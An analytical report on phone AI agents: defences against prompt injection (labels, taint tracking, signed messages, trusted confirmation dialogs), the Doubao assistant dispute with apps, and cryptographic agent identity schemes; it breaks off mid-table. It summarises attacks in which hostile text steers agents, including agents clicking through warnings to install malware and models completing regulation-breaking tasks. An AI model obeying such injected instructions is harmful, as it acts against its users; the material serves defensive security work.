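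Four frameworks built a command on the computer by joining fixed text to the text the model produced for typing. Certain characters in the model's text could make the computer run part of it as a separate command. The attack worked in all 20 trials on each framework. In the AppAgent demonstration, it let an app on the phone run a command on the user's computer.

This resembles prompt injection, because a program treats data as an instruction after joining the two. Programmers can prevent the first problem completely by passing the command and the typed text as separate items, but they have no equally reliable way to separate p and d, since the model reads both in the same sequence.

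### Labels that the model has to respect

The nearest equivalent is to label each piece of text with its source. Zou and colleagues do this in Aura, where the software builds the model's input in this order:

1. fixed rules, including one that tells the model to treat results from apps as data and never as instructions
2. the user's request, inside one pair of labels
3. results from apps, inside another pair
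4. the history of the task, inside a third
5. a reminder to ignore any instructions found in the data.

The software can apply the labels correctly every time if it has a record of where the text came from. It must also remove any imitation labels from the data, or an attacker could write one that appears to end the app's results and begin the user's request. The labels work only if the model follows the rule about them, but that rule is itself an instruction, and an attacker can write text meant to make the model ignore it. Zou and colleagues' claim that this arrangement ensures that hostile text cannot change the agent's course is therefore too strong.

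A label can also be too broad. If everything from WeChat has the same label, the model still has to separate John's words from the app's own. To label a screenshot more precisely, the software would first have to identify which parts John wrote. Aura's structured messages avoid this problem, but a screen-driven agent doesn't receive them.

Aura also checks text against a list of known attack phrases and can send it to a second model online for further checking. The list will miss new wording, and the second model can make mistakes. Du and colleagues mention other approaches, including training a model on inputs that keep instructions and data separate, but note that these were still untested on phones.

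### Tracking untrusted data

Another approach is to limit what the agent can do if the model is fooled. Aura tags each item in memory with its origin. The user's filtered input and the system's own internal state count as verified. Everything from web pages, other apps and the clipboard counts as tainted, because an attacker could have written it. The tag stays with the item in long-term memory, and anything the agent derives from a tainted item is also tainted.

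Suppose the user asks the agent to pay John for lunch, and the agent takes the account number from John's message. The number is tagged as tainted, so Aura stops the payment when the agent tries to use it. The user sees the details and must physically approve them, which removes the tag and lets the payment continue. If the number came from an attacker, the user has a chance to notice, even if the model failed to detect the attack.

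This is stronger than a label because software outside the model stops the payment. It could also help with poisoned memory, since the false bank preference would still have its tag weeks later. However, it is hard to tell which of the agent's outputs derive from which inputs. A model mixes everything it reads, so any output that follows a tainted message could depend on it. A strict system would taint nearly everything after the first web page and constantly ask for approval, while a looser one would miss some of the attacker's influence.

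Tags on data can also miss an attack that supplies no data. A hostile message might persuade the agent to delete a folder that the user named earlier. The folder's name would pass verification because it came from the user, even though the decision to delete the folder came from the attacker. The software would have to track what influenced the choice of action, as well as where the data came from.

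### Signatures that the model cannot overrule

When one program sends a message to another, the software can check the sender before the message reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues recommend a permission that Android grants only to apps signed with the same developer key, so that an agent and its keyboard can exchange text without other developers' apps receiving it. Alternatively, the agent can address the message to one named component.

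Aura also has an app's agent sign each result it sends. The signed package includes a timestamp and identifiers from the operating system, and can include evidence from the trusted execution environment (TEE). A protected module called the Agent Kernel checks the signature and rejects the result if the check fails.

The model has no part in this check, so an attacker without the private key will not get a message through by wording it persuasively. If a label is used instead, the attacker only needs to write something the model will follow.

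But if WeChat signs a result that contains John's latest message, the valid signature also covers any hostile instruction in that message. The agent would still need a label or a tag to avoid treating that instruction as the user's.

### Protecting what the user types and approves

An agent can't verify that text in its app's ordinary text box came from the user, because another app with an accessibility service may be able to put text there. A protected input path would use an operating system window that accepts only input from the physical touchscreen or keyboard. The system could then sign the request before passing it to the agent.

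Voice is harder to protect because a microphone alone cannot establish that a sound came from the user. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Esposito and colleagues in which a device obeyed commands played through its own loudspeaker.

Even a perfect input path accepts whatever the user enters. Someone might paste a long email into the request box and ask the agent to deal with it, without noticing a hostile instruction near the end. The signature would be valid because the user did submit that text. Aura's rule that clipboard data is tainted might help if the software kept pasted text separate from typed text, but it would not help if the user typed out a stranger's instructions by hand. The best remaining protection then is to ask the user to confirm the action itself.

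Such a question is useful only if the agent cannot answer it. In one attack by Du and colleagues, the agent had to get past both a browser warning about a harmful file and an installation prompt to install malware. Mobile-Agent-E completed the installation in nine of ten trials and AppAgent in six.

The model should not decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Zhang and colleagues point out that hostile text can make a dangerous action look routine, so the model never asks. They recommend basing that decision on the action itself. For example, the software could require the user's approval for every payment to a new recipient, whatever reason the model gives.

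Finally, the user has to see the true details. If another app can draw over the dialog, the user may approve one payment while the agent makes another. Android 9 added a feature for this in 2018, called Android Protected Confirmation. An app supplies a short text, and the TEE displays it on a screen that the ordinary operating system cannot alter. The user approves it with a physical button, and the TEE signs the text. A bank could check the signature to confirm that someone holding the phone had approved those exact words.

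This facility needs hardware support, so a developer cannot assume that every phone has it. It also does not solve the agent's problem of recognising a genuine dialog. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that Android still gave third-party agents no trusted sign to distinguish a real system dialog from an overlay, and they proposed using a trusted execution environment for security-critical dialogs.

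The wording of the confirmation matters as much as the display. A user asked only "Continue with your task?" could give a valid signature without knowing that the task now included sending a verification code to a stranger. The confirmation should name the action, the recipient and anything that cannot be undone. The software should take these details from the command it is about to carry out, not from the model's description of it.

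## Letting an app know which agent is acting

When a tap lands on the Send button in John's chat, WeChat has to decide whether to send the message. It can detect which account is logged in, which phone it is running on, and where and when the tap landed. But the user, an approved agent and a malicious program could all tap that button in the same account on the same phone. A password at login doesn't distinguish them either, because the agent and the malware can wait until the user has logged in.

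Websites can detect agents slightly more easily than phone apps can. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* that software controlling a web browser normally leaves technical traces that a site can look for. A phone agent's taps reach an app as touch events, without those traces.

Zou and colleagues argue that this forces app developers to choose between letting malware through and locking agents out. Many apps already look for signs of malware, such as a phone whose owner has removed Android's usual restrictions, a program that alters other programs as they run, or a suspicious accessibility service. An agent can trigger the same checks, so developers would have to relax them to let it in.

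Some apps have a middle option. A shopping app could let any software browse and compare prices, then ask for the user's fingerprint before taking a payment. The fingerprint would show that a person was there, though not that they had read what they were paying for. A chat app has fewer good places for such a check, since people would soon tire of touching a sensor for every message.

### The signals that apps have now

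An app can check which Android accessibility services the user has turned on. This helps against malware, which often relies on these services, but screen readers are accessibility services too. An app that refused to run whenever one was on would lock out many blind users. It would also miss agents that use the debugging connection or come built into the phone. An app can also check whether debugging is on, but many software developers leave it on for their own work.

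An app can mark a window as secure, and Android then leaves its contents out of ordinary screenshots and recordings. An accessibility service can still read the window's element list and press its buttons. Since Android 14, developers can also mark single elements as sensitive, so that only services declared as tools for people with disabilities can read them. The service's own developer makes that declaration, and Google relies largely on its store review to catch false declarations. These measures hide information from an agent without identifying it, and secure windows also stop people from taking screenshots of their own accounts.

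On phones with Google's services, an app can request a signed report through Google's Play Integrity service. The report covers whether the app is a version Google Play recognises and whether the phone is a genuine, certified device. This is useful against emulators and tampered phones. But a certified phone with a built-in agent would pass, and a phone whose owner has installed a different version of Android may fail even if no agent or malware is involved.

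An optional part of the report, called app access risk, is closer to what WeChat would want to know. It indicates whether other running apps could record the screen, draw over it or control the phone, and it distinguishes apps that came from Google Play or with the phone from those that came from elsewhere. It does not name the apps or show whether any of them made the last tap, and a screen recorder or remote-support tool can trigger the same warning as an agent. Google excludes accessibility services that have passed an extra review, which spares disabled users some false alarms but also means the report won't flag one of those services if it is harmful.

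Most of the phones in the dispute described below could not use these reports. The Hans India's *Fragmented apps, devices hinder agentic AI development in China* explains that China blocks Google, so phone makers there have built their own replacements for its services. Chinese app companies presumably rely on those replacements and their own checks.

One such check is behavioural risk scoring, in which the app compares the current touches and page visits with what it expects from a person. The straight, evenly timed touches reported in *Mind the Gap* would suggest an agent. Speed might too, since Sun and colleagues timed one open model at 58.2 seconds per task, against an average of 78 seconds for people doing the same tasks by hand. But an agent can slow down, and a person with a tremor or an unusual input device may look more like software than the agent does.

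Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms, because most sessions are human. Let r be the share of sessions in which software is tapping, d the share of those that the app detects, and f the share of human sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged sessions that really involve software is

rd ÷ (rd + (1 − r)f).

If one session in 1,000 is automated, and the app catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of human sessions, only about 9% of the flagged sessions are automated. These numbers are illustrative, but an app with hundreds of millions of users has good reason not to ban people on this evidence alone. Even a correct flag shows only that some software is tapping, not which agent it is.

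In practice, apps often seem not to block agents. Sun and colleagues ran five models on a physical phone with commercial apps, giving them 50 tasks that broke Chinese regulations, such as manipulating reviews. The models completed 68.8% of the tasks on average. The study did not test the apps' defences, and the researchers reset the phone by hand between runs. Apps might more easily spot repeated abuse from many accounts.

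### How malware could pass as an approved agent

Suppose WeChat's developers decide to make an exception for one well-known assistant. If WeChat checked only the package name, it would also accept a forged assistant with that name, just as an agent that checks only the package name would open a forged WeChat. Comparing signing certificates would detect the forgery.

Having the real assistant installed as well would not help. The malware could tap while the assistant was idle, and WeChat could use the certificate to confirm that an approved assistant was installed, but not to identify which app had tapped.

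Recognising the assistant by its behaviour would be worse, because it is much easier to make software tap like other software than like a person. If WeChat treated machine-like touches as the sign of a legitimate assistant, malware could pass as one by producing them.

An attacker may not need to impersonate the agent, since action rebinding redirects the agent's own taps. Knowing the agent's identity would let a shopping app's operator complain to the right company afterwards, but it would not stop the purchase.

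The claim that malware could pose as an approved agent is inferred from how Android works, and there seems to be no public demonstration of it. Zou and colleagues' identity experiment tested only whether the agent could recognise a fake app. Attackers have had little reason to pose as an agent, since they gain nothing by it if an app makes no exceptions for agents. That would change if apps began to admit agents by name.

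### The Doubao phone

The problem became a public dispute in early December 2025, when ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, an engineering sample with a preview of Doubao Mobile Assistant. According to 香港01's *豆包AI手機遭微信阿里限制？*, a user could ask for the best price on a product, and the assistant would search several shopping apps, collect coupons and place the cheapest order, leaving the user to pay.

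Users soon found that WeChat no longer worked properly on the phone. Taobao (Alibaba's shopping app), the payment app Alipay and several banking apps then restricted the phone too. WeChat said it had taken no specific action against the phone, which is plausible if its ordinary risk checks were responsible. Kenh14's *Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp*, a Vietnamese news report, describes WeChat sessions that stopped midway with warnings about an abnormal login environment. It attributes these interruptions to automatic scoring of how people swipe, scroll and pause, but offers no evidence from inside Tencent, WeChat's owner.

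The same report describes banking apps that refused transfers until the user turned the assistant off. This is crude, but it makes sense for a bank that knows the assistant is turned on but can't tell which taps come from it.

Some apps may have recognised the phone instead of the agent. 世界新聞網's *AI權限爭議後 豆包新款手機下季亮相* cites Ren Ju, founder of a phone-agent company, who linked the speed of the blocking to the small number of users and the single phone model. An app can read the phone's model name, so it could refuse every M153 without detecting any automation. It is not clear whether any app did this. If Ren is right, an assistant spread across many brands of phone would be harder to block, and so would malware that behaved like it.

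On 5 December, ByteDance announced limits of its own. TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) lists restrictions on score boosting and automatically collecting promotional rewards, and tighter limits on financial apps and some uses in games. These uses could cost an app's owner money or make the app less fair, even if the phone's owner had asked for every tap.

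The companies then argued over whose permission mattered. 心月 (2025) reports that Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's video app Douyin, said the phone's owner had authorised the assistant and that this had nothing to do with hacking. In January 2026, Tencent's chairman Ma Huateng told staff that the company firmly opposed the phone's method. His reason, according to 世界新聞網's *騰訊、字節交火…馬化騰稱旗幟鮮明反對豆包手機操作模式*, was that sending recordings of people's screens to the cloud was "extremely unsafe and irresponsible". The Doubao team replied that it acted only with the user's authorisation, encrypted the data in transit, and did not store it or train models on it.

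That reply addresses the user's privacy, but it gives WeChat no way to confirm that a particular tap came from Doubao or that the user asked for it.

### The consumer release and a false alarm

ByteDance released the consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026. The feature that operates other apps was still in beta, according to Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*. The first phone to carry the assistant, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later. It has a dedicated AI key with a fingerprint sensor. According to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】豆包手機助手發布消費者版本，首款新機9月16日發售*, the key lets the owner call the assistant without unlocking the phone a second time. The assistant can check who is pressing the key, but the target app receives none of that evidence.

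Within about ten days, players using the new phone reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was removing them with a warning about an abnormal device environment. 世界新聞網's *搭載豆包手機助手 NaviX Ultra玩「王者榮耀」遭無預警封號 官方致歉* describes a test in which the game suspended a reporter's account for one minute for using a third-party tool, although the reporter had not turned on the phone's screen-operating feature. The Doubao team denied that the assistant had done anything in the game, and Tencent's customer service said its security staff were looking into similar complaints.

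An unnamed source said that the game's checks had been in use for some time and that nobody had adjusted them for this phone, according to IT之家's *第二代豆包手机”努比亚 NaviX Ultra 玩《王者荣耀》遭强制下线？*. That would fit a false alarm in which the game reacted to software that could have tapped the screen but had not. Tencent does not publish its detection rules, which makes sense for a company fighting cheats, but outsiders therefore cannot determine whether this was a false alarm.

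### A protocol for refusing

With the consumer version, ByteDance introduced a protocol that lets developers allow or refuse screen automation in their apps. 第一财经's *豆包手机助手将陆续放开第三方应用操作权限* (2026), which relays ByteDance's announcement, gives its name as Screen Automation Execution Protocol, or SAEP. 聯合新聞網's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕* has the acronym as SEAP, which doesn't match the order of the initials.

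Under the Doubao phone assistant's GUI cooperation protocol, a developer can refuse all access or set separate limits on screenshots, simulated input and changes to content. 董 (2026) explains in *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* that developers can either build the protocol into their apps or answer an email from ByteDance. For the first 30 days, the assistant would operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps, and apps whose developers had agreed.

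The default changed when this period ended on 14 October. ByteDance then began letting the assistant operate apps whose developers had not refused, in stages based on risk, according to 萬's *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*. Developers can still refuse at any time, but a small developer who has never heard of SAEP may now find the assistant using their app.

By that date, 155 apps had refused. Tencent and its affiliates accounted for 66 of them, including WeChat, and Alibaba's group for 23, including Taobao and Alipay. Together they made up 57% of the list. A week later, on 21 October, the list had grown to 166, according to 联合早报's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力*. That day, ByteDance announced limits on what the assistant could do in banking, trust, payment, online finance and credit apps. The limits cover the whole sector, so each bank doesn't have to send in a refusal.

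SAEP appears to record permissions and refusals without authenticating the agent. Press accounts describe how developers declare their wishes and how ByteDance acts on them, but none mentions a key, certificate or signature that the assistant could use to prove to an app that it is Doubao. ByteDance's own software has to obey a developer's declaration, but malware can ignore it.

SAEP resembles robots.txt, a file that many websites have published for decades listing what automated visitors may fetch. Well-behaved programs follow the file's rules. Cloudflare's *推出智能体就绪度评分。检查您的站点是否已为智能体做好准备* contrasts robots.txt with Web Bot Auth, a draft standard under which a program signs its requests and the website checks the signature against a published public key. Phone apps have no equivalent of Web Bot Auth for checking which agent made a tap.

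SAEP is still useful to a bank that refuses Doubao. If ByteDance keeps its promise, the bank no longer has to detect Doubao and can treat any remaining automation as unwelcome. SAEP is less useful to a developer who allows Doubao, because an app that stops flagging automated taps so that Doubao can work also stops flagging automated taps from any other source.

### Why apps refuse

Banks worry about account safety and exposed private data, including verification codes that arrive as notifications while an agent is reading the screen. They also worry about who would pay for a mistaken transfer or share trade, which can be hard to reverse. 최 reports in *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동* that it is unclear whether the bank, the user, the AI company or the phone maker would be responsible.

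Without an agent identity, that question is harder to settle, because the bank's records would show a transfer from the user's phone and account but not whether the user or the assistant pressed the button. Users could blame the assistant for payments they made themselves and later regretted, and might be unable to prove it when the assistant was at fault. If the user makes the final tap, as Doubao requires for payments, the bank has a better argument that a person approved the transfer, though the agent may already have filled in the wrong recipient.

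Other reasons are commercial. Shopping apps earn money from advertising and from deciding which products people see first. If an agent compares the products and picks one, the app may still handle the order, but it loses much of its influence over the choice, and sellers may question paying for a high place in its search results. 萬 adds that ByteDance has its own advertising and shopping businesses, so Alibaba would be giving this influence to a competitor.

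It is hard to tell from a refusal which reason mattered more. Banks and telephone companies have less advertising to protect, so their refusals are better evidence of concern about security and liability. Competition seems a likelier explanation for the refusals by DeepSeek and Kimi, which are AI products. WeChat and Taobao have strong motives of both kinds. Tencent's objection to sending screens to the cloud could be sincere and also suit its business.

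A trustworthy way of identifying agents would therefore remove only some of the obstacles. A bank might accept an agent it could identify and hold to account, but Taobao might use the same technology to block a rival's agent more reliably.

### Authorised interfaces

Several companies avoid the problem by giving agents a separate way in. The agent sends a structured request to an interface that the app's developer has built, and does not have to find a button on the screen. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」* describes two Chinese products that work like this:

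- Alibaba's Qwen assistant works with the group's own apps, including Taobao, Alipay and the navigation app Amap. Once the user has authorised it, it can compare prices, book hotels and order food, and it keeps a full log of what it does.
- STEPX Neo, from the AI company StepFun, relies on agreements with nearly 100 businesses, among them Alipay and the travel company Trip.com. It handles less sensitive tasks, such as tickets and travel.

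Qwen's case is easier because Alibaba owns both the agent and the apps. StepFun had to persuade other companies, so its agreements are better evidence that app makers will cooperate with an outside agent, at least for tasks in which a mistake does little harm.

Although Tencent refuses Doubao, it has taken a similar course and is willing to deal with some agents on its own terms. In June 2026, WeChat began letting developers of mini-programs (small apps that run inside WeChat) connect them to AI services. Tencent is also working with phone makers, including Honor, to let phone assistants call some WeChat functions with authorisation.

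ByteDance has been negotiating too, and by early 2026 it had reportedly agreed permissions with some companies for ride-hailing, food delivery and ticketing, while continuing to read screens. The reports on these Chinese schemes don't explain how an app checks which agent is calling, so they are better evidence of business agreements than of secure identification.

Android has a general facility of this kind, called AppFunctions. An app publishes functions, such as creating a note, and an assistant with a special permission can call them. With each request, Android gives the app the caller's package name and signing information. The app can then compare the caller's certificate with one it trusts, which is the same check as in the earlier procedure but in the other direction. Because the operating system supplies this information, malware can't gain access by copying the assistant's name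 or style of tapping.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the app learns about the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The app's developer | At most, that some software may be tapping | Shuts out useful agents and some human users |
| Declared permission, such as SAEP | The developer, if the agent's maker cooperates | Nothing from the tap itself | Malware can ignore the declaration |
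| Authorised interface | The developer and the agent's maker | Which agent is calling, if the interface checks | Works only for functions that the developer offers |

The last of these weaknesses is serious, because developers have little reason to build interfaces for an agent with few users. They may also leave out functions that would hurt their business, such as comparing prices with a competitor. Agents will probably keep reading the screen to use the remaining apps and functions, and their taps there would still be anonymous.

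Keeping a list of trusted certificates is manageable for WeChat and a few phone makers. It would be a burden for thousands of small developers, which is one reason Aura proposes a shared registry.

### Consent from the user and the app

Li's argument rests on the user's consent alone. Before the Doubao phone appeared, 韩 (2025) reported an opposing view in China's *Legal Daily*. Yang Zijiang, one of the people interviewed, argued that the maker of an agent also needs permission from the companies whose apps the agent operates, even if the maker advertises that those apps need no changes. In his view, an assistant that builds its service on other companies' apps without permission is free-riding and may be competing unfairly.

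This was one person's legal opinion, not a binding rule. The report summarised by The Hans India describes a continuing contest in China, rather than a settled requirement, over regulations and standards for agents, including those on data access and security authentication.

Requiring consent from both the user and the app seems reasonable for actions that affect the app's owner or other people. Users have every right to have software read their messages aloud, but a shop has a fair interest in knowing who is collecting its coupons. But app companies could use their veto to keep customers away from rivals. A rule might address this by letting an app refuse unidentified agents while requiring it to treat identified ones equally. Regulators would then have to decide which refusals were really about security.

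As written, SAEP comes fairly close to dual consent. The user requests the task, the developer can refuse it, and ByteDance's software is supposed to respect both decisions. But the app receives no evidence of either decision. If a developer permits reading but forbids posting, and a post appears, the app cannot determine whether Doubao broke the rule, malware did, or the user typed the post.

An authorised interface can supply part of that evidence, since the app can refuse any caller it doesn't recognise. The user's consent is harder to verify, because WeChat would have only the assistant's claim that the user wanted a message sent.

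## Issuing a cryptographic identity to an agent

When an assistant calls a function that WeChat has published, Android gives WeChat the assistant's signing certificate. This works if the assistant is on the same phone and WeChat's developers already know who made it. A small developer may not know the maker, and a bank's server has no direct way to find out from Android which app is calling. In both cases, someone has to vouch for the agent by issuing a credential that it can present to apps and servers that don't already recognize it.

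Aura identifies an agent with a credential, a signed statement linking the agent to a public key and to limits on what it may do. A registry vets agents, signs their credentials and revokes them when necessary. Zou and colleagues call the credential the Agent Identity Card and the registry the Global Agent Registry.

### What the identity names

A credential for Doubao could identify ByteDance, one version of the app, the copy on one phone, one user's account, or the model that makes the decisions. What someone can conclude from the credential depends on which of these it identifies.

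| The identity names | What a verifier can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Which company is responsible | Which of its products is acting |
| The software build | This is the exact code that someone reviewed | Whose phone it is running on |
| The installed copy | This is the same copy as last time | Who made it |
| The user's account | Whose assistant it is | Whether that person wanted this action |
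| The model | Which model chose the action | Which software carried it out |

A bank would probably want an agent's identity to specify the developer, so that it knows whom to complain to, and the installed copy, so that it can block one stolen phone without blocking everyone else. It has less need to know the user's account, since the user has already logged in to the bank.

Aura's identifier combines the developer, the app's code signature and the user's account, and each installed copy also gets its own key. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design for agents on any kind of computer. It links an agent to its developer, a digest of its code, its operator and the context in which it runs, such as the organisation and region. The operator is a person who has signed in through a service like Google or GitHub, and on a phone would presumably be the user. Neither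 design includes the agent's AI model in its identity.

### From enrolment to a working credential

Aura's procedure starts before anyone installs the agent:

1. **The developer enrols.** The registry vets the developer's account. The developer creates a signing key inside dedicated security hardware, and the key never leaves the developer's own infrastructure.
2. **The phone maker builds in the registry's root keys.** These public keys become part of the secure boot chain, the series of checks in which each piece of startup software verifies the next. If the Agent Kernel, Aura's checking module, fails its own check, it does not load and the phone's agent functions stay off.
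3. **The phone generates a key pair.** When the user installs the agent or first logs in, the Agent Kernel has the TEE create a key pair for that copy. The kernel gets only a handle, which lets it request signatures without seeing the private key.
4. **The registry reviews the request.** A privileged part of the operating system sends the agent's identifier, the new public key and a list of permissions that the developer has signed. The registry compares the list with the platform's rules. It would refuse a calculator that asked for the camera, for example.
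5. **The registry signs the credential** and returns it to the phone.
6. **The kernel binds the credential to the app.** It stores the credential and records which Android user ID and package signature it belongs to. When a process later asks for a signature, the kernel checks that the process has that user ID and signature.

The second step prevents malware that has taken over Android from adding a false registry. The last step matters because malware can copy the credential file, which isn't secret, but can't get the TEE to sign with the matching private key.

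The fourth step seems to have a gap, because in Aura's procedure the registry receives a public key without proof that the private key is in a TEE. Someone with a modified phone could generate the key pair in ordinary software, obtain a valid credential and copy the private key to many machines. The registry could prevent this by sending a random value and requiring an Android key attestation that contains it, as in the digital driving licence procedure. This would be a small addition, since Aura's TEE can already produce attestations about the kernel.

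The binding in the last step can also match more than one app, because two apps from the same developer can share a user ID and the kernel's record would then fit either of them. The damage is limited to one developer's products, but a carelessly written game could still gain the use of a payment app's key.

### The formula and a sample credential

Zou and colleagues define the credential as

C_agent = Sign_GAR(DID_agent ∥ K_pub ∥ S_max).

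DID_agent is the agent's identifier, K_pub is its public key, and S_max is its capability limit, the signed list of everything the agent may ever ask to do. Sign_GAR is the registry's signature over all three joined together. A verifier needs the three fields as well as the signature, so in practice the credential must contain both.

This is roughly what a credential for an invented payment app might contain:

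| Part | Sample content |
|---|---|
| DID_agent | An identifier for the developer Example Pay Ltd, the code signature of com.example.pay, and one user's account |
| K_pub | The public key whose private key is in this phone's TEE |
| S_max, permissions | Read the balance; look up a payee; prepare and submit a payment |
| S_max, internet domains | api.pay.example |
| Signature | The registry's signature over everything above |

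If malware adds "read contacts" to the permissions, the signature no longer matches and the kernel rejects the credential. If the app tries to send data to a server outside the listed domain, the kernel blocks the connection. The definition of S_max covers permissions and domains but does not mention amounts of money, so a limit of, say, 500 yuan per payment would have to be set elsewhere.

The credential shows that the registry approved this combination of agent, key and limits. The app must also sign a fresh random value with the private key to show that it is that agent.

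If software implemented ∥ by joining the fields end to end, "pay" followed by "ments.read" would produce the same text as "payments" followed by ".read", and the same signature would cover both. A real format therefore needs strict rules about where each field begins and ends.

### What the formula leaves out

There is no expiry date in the formula, so a credential would stay valid until someone revoked it. There is no serial number either, which makes revocation awkward. If a user has the payment app on two phones, both copies have the same developer, code signature and account, and therefore the same DID_agent. Only their keys differ. Revoking the identifier after the loss of one phone would also disable the other. A fuller version might be

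C_agent = Sign_GAR(issuer ∥ serial ∥ DID_agent ∥ K_pub ∥ S_max ∥ t_start ∥ t_end),

where t_start and t_end mark the period of validity.

The short formula may just be a summary. In InterSAGE, Zou and colleagues list the same three fields but also describe credentials that expire and keys that the operator can replace without changing the agent's identity.

A shorter-lived credential gives a thief less time to use it, but the registry has to issue replacements more often. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), an individual proposal with no standing as a standard, includes a sample agent certificate that names an owner and lasts one hour. If 100 million installed agents each needed a new credential every hour, the registry would have to sign about 28,000 a second, and the credentials on a phone that was offline for an afternoon would expire. If credentials lasted a week, the registry would sign about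 165 a second.

Updates cause another difficulty because Aura's "code signature" could mean either the developer's certificate or a signature on one exact build. If it means the certificate, the credential survives every update, including one that an intruder has slipped into the developer's release. If it means the build, every update requires a new credential for every user. InterSAGE uses a digest of the code, which the registry checks when it issues the credential. However, the record in Aura's kernel consists of a user ID and a package signature, and neither would necessarily change with an update. The registry could publish a signed list of approved builds for each app. The kernel could then check a new build against the list, and users could keep their credentials.

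Leaving the model out of the credential may matter more than any of these. A developer can replace a model that runs in the cloud without changing anything on the phone, so the credential would remain valid. In the *GhostEI-Bench* tests, GPT-5 was much harder to attack than GPT-4o, even within the same framework. Replacing a stronger model with a weaker one could therefore make an approved agent much easier to attack, and the registry would have no record of the change.

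The developer could sign a statement naming the model with each response, but the verifier would have to trust the developer. Running the model in a TEE in the data centre and having the hardware attest to what it had loaded would provide stronger evidence. Either method would let a bank identify which model made a decision, which is useful after an accident, but the bank would still need test results to know how well that model resists hostile text.

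Another weakness of InterSAGE is that its printed formula for the credential contains only the registry's signature, although Zou and colleagues claim that each part of the identity has its own. They rely on those separate signatures to argue that an attacker who steals an operator's login cannot pose as a different developer. With only the registry's signature, someone checking the credential has to trust the registry to have checked the rest, and the paper's security analysis assumes that the registry is honest and its root key safe.

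### Showing a fingerprint on the screen

Aura advises each app to display its credential's fingerprint, a short digest of the credential, so that the user and the operating system can confirm that the app is genuine. This doesn't work against a counterfeit, which can copy the characters on screen as easily as it can copy a logo.

The counterfeit may not need to show the right fingerprint, because most users would have no way to recognise a wrong one. Every installed copy has its own key, so each copy's credential has a different fingerprint, and the developer can't publish a single value for users to check against.

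A safer design would have the operating system display the result of its own check. The user could open a system panel that apps cannot draw over, where the kernel would show the verified developer of the app in the foreground. A phone agent could get this information directly from the kernel, without reading the fingerprint from the screen.

### Other ways to issue an identity

Aura's credential is one of several current designs, and the others are further along as standards or products. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol through which agents find each other and exchange work. In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. In *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the foundation claims that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that it is in production use on mobile platforms. According to Waxell, a vendor's blog, the foundation says these uses include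 Huawei's HarmonyOS assistant and WeChat integrations. The foundation was describing its partners' deployments, and its account does not establish that any of them use signed identities.

Each A2A agent has a card, a file that describes its skills and gives the address to which other agents should send work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the developer puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and field order, and then signs it. The standard form solves the problem of ambiguous joins. The verifier rebuilds this form, fetches the public key that the signature refers to, and uses the key to check that the signature matches the card.

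An attacker can also copy a trusted agent's card, change the address to their own, sign the card with their own key and publish that key. The signature would be mathematically valid. Ghumare therefore separates the integrity of the card from the identity of the signer, and the verifier has to decide whether the organisation behind the key should be given the work. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signing is optional and that whoever runs the system has to decide which signers to accept and how to handle revoked keys. A2A has no standard registry to help with this. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) similarly criticises A2A for leaving authorisation to implementers.

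A card can also carry a prompt injection, because the client's model reads the descriptions in it. A valid signature does not make those descriptions safe to follow, just as WeChat's signature would not make John's messages safe.

Aura borrows more directly from two specifications of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that leads to a document containing its owner's public keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of such a name, for example that an agent has passed a review. Zou and colleagues also cite *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025), as one of the proposals that inspired Aura's credential.

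Version 2.0 of the credential specification became a W3C Recommendation in May 2025, according to the reference list in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026). *AIP* (2026) reports that version 1.1 of the identifier specification became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage before final approval, in March 2026.

*AIP*, which proposes a competing identity protocol, argues that decentralised identifiers (DIDs) do not remove the need for a central authority. Anyone can create an identifier and prove that they control it, but a stranger still needs an outside reason to trust them. This seems right for phone agents. A fake payment assistant could have a valid DID, but it would lack a statement from an issuer that the bank recognises.

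*AIP* also objects that lookups are slow for most types of DID because they depend on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. That objection applies less to the design in the *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025), which uses ordinary web servers because of doubts about whether blockchains can handle enough agents. Aura does not specify a type of DID, so it could use either a blockchain or web servers. The formats can also be combined, as in the design in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), where A2A agents exchange verifiable credentials to establish trust.

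BlockA2A, an earlier framework from Aura's research group, put identities and audit records on a blockchain. InterSAGE, by the same group, explains that transaction delays, fees and the need for every participant to share a ledger limited where BlockA2A could be used, so it uses an ordinary registry and makes the blockchain optional. *TessIndex* (2026), a registry for agents that buy and sell things, keeps one record in a central database and another on a blockchain. A blockchain makes it hard to secretly rewrite an entry, but it doesn't prevent someone from adding a false one.

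Android key attestation solves a narrower problem. It describes how the key is stored and the state of the phone, and can include the package name and signing certificate of the app that requested the key, though Android supplies the app details, not the TEE. The process doesn't involve anyone vetting the developer or agreeing to limits on the agent.

| Format | Current status | What a valid signature shows | What a phone agent still needs |
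|---|---|---|---|
| A2A signed card | Version 1.0 | The card has not changed since the key's holder signed it | A list of trusted signers, and a link to the copy on the phone |
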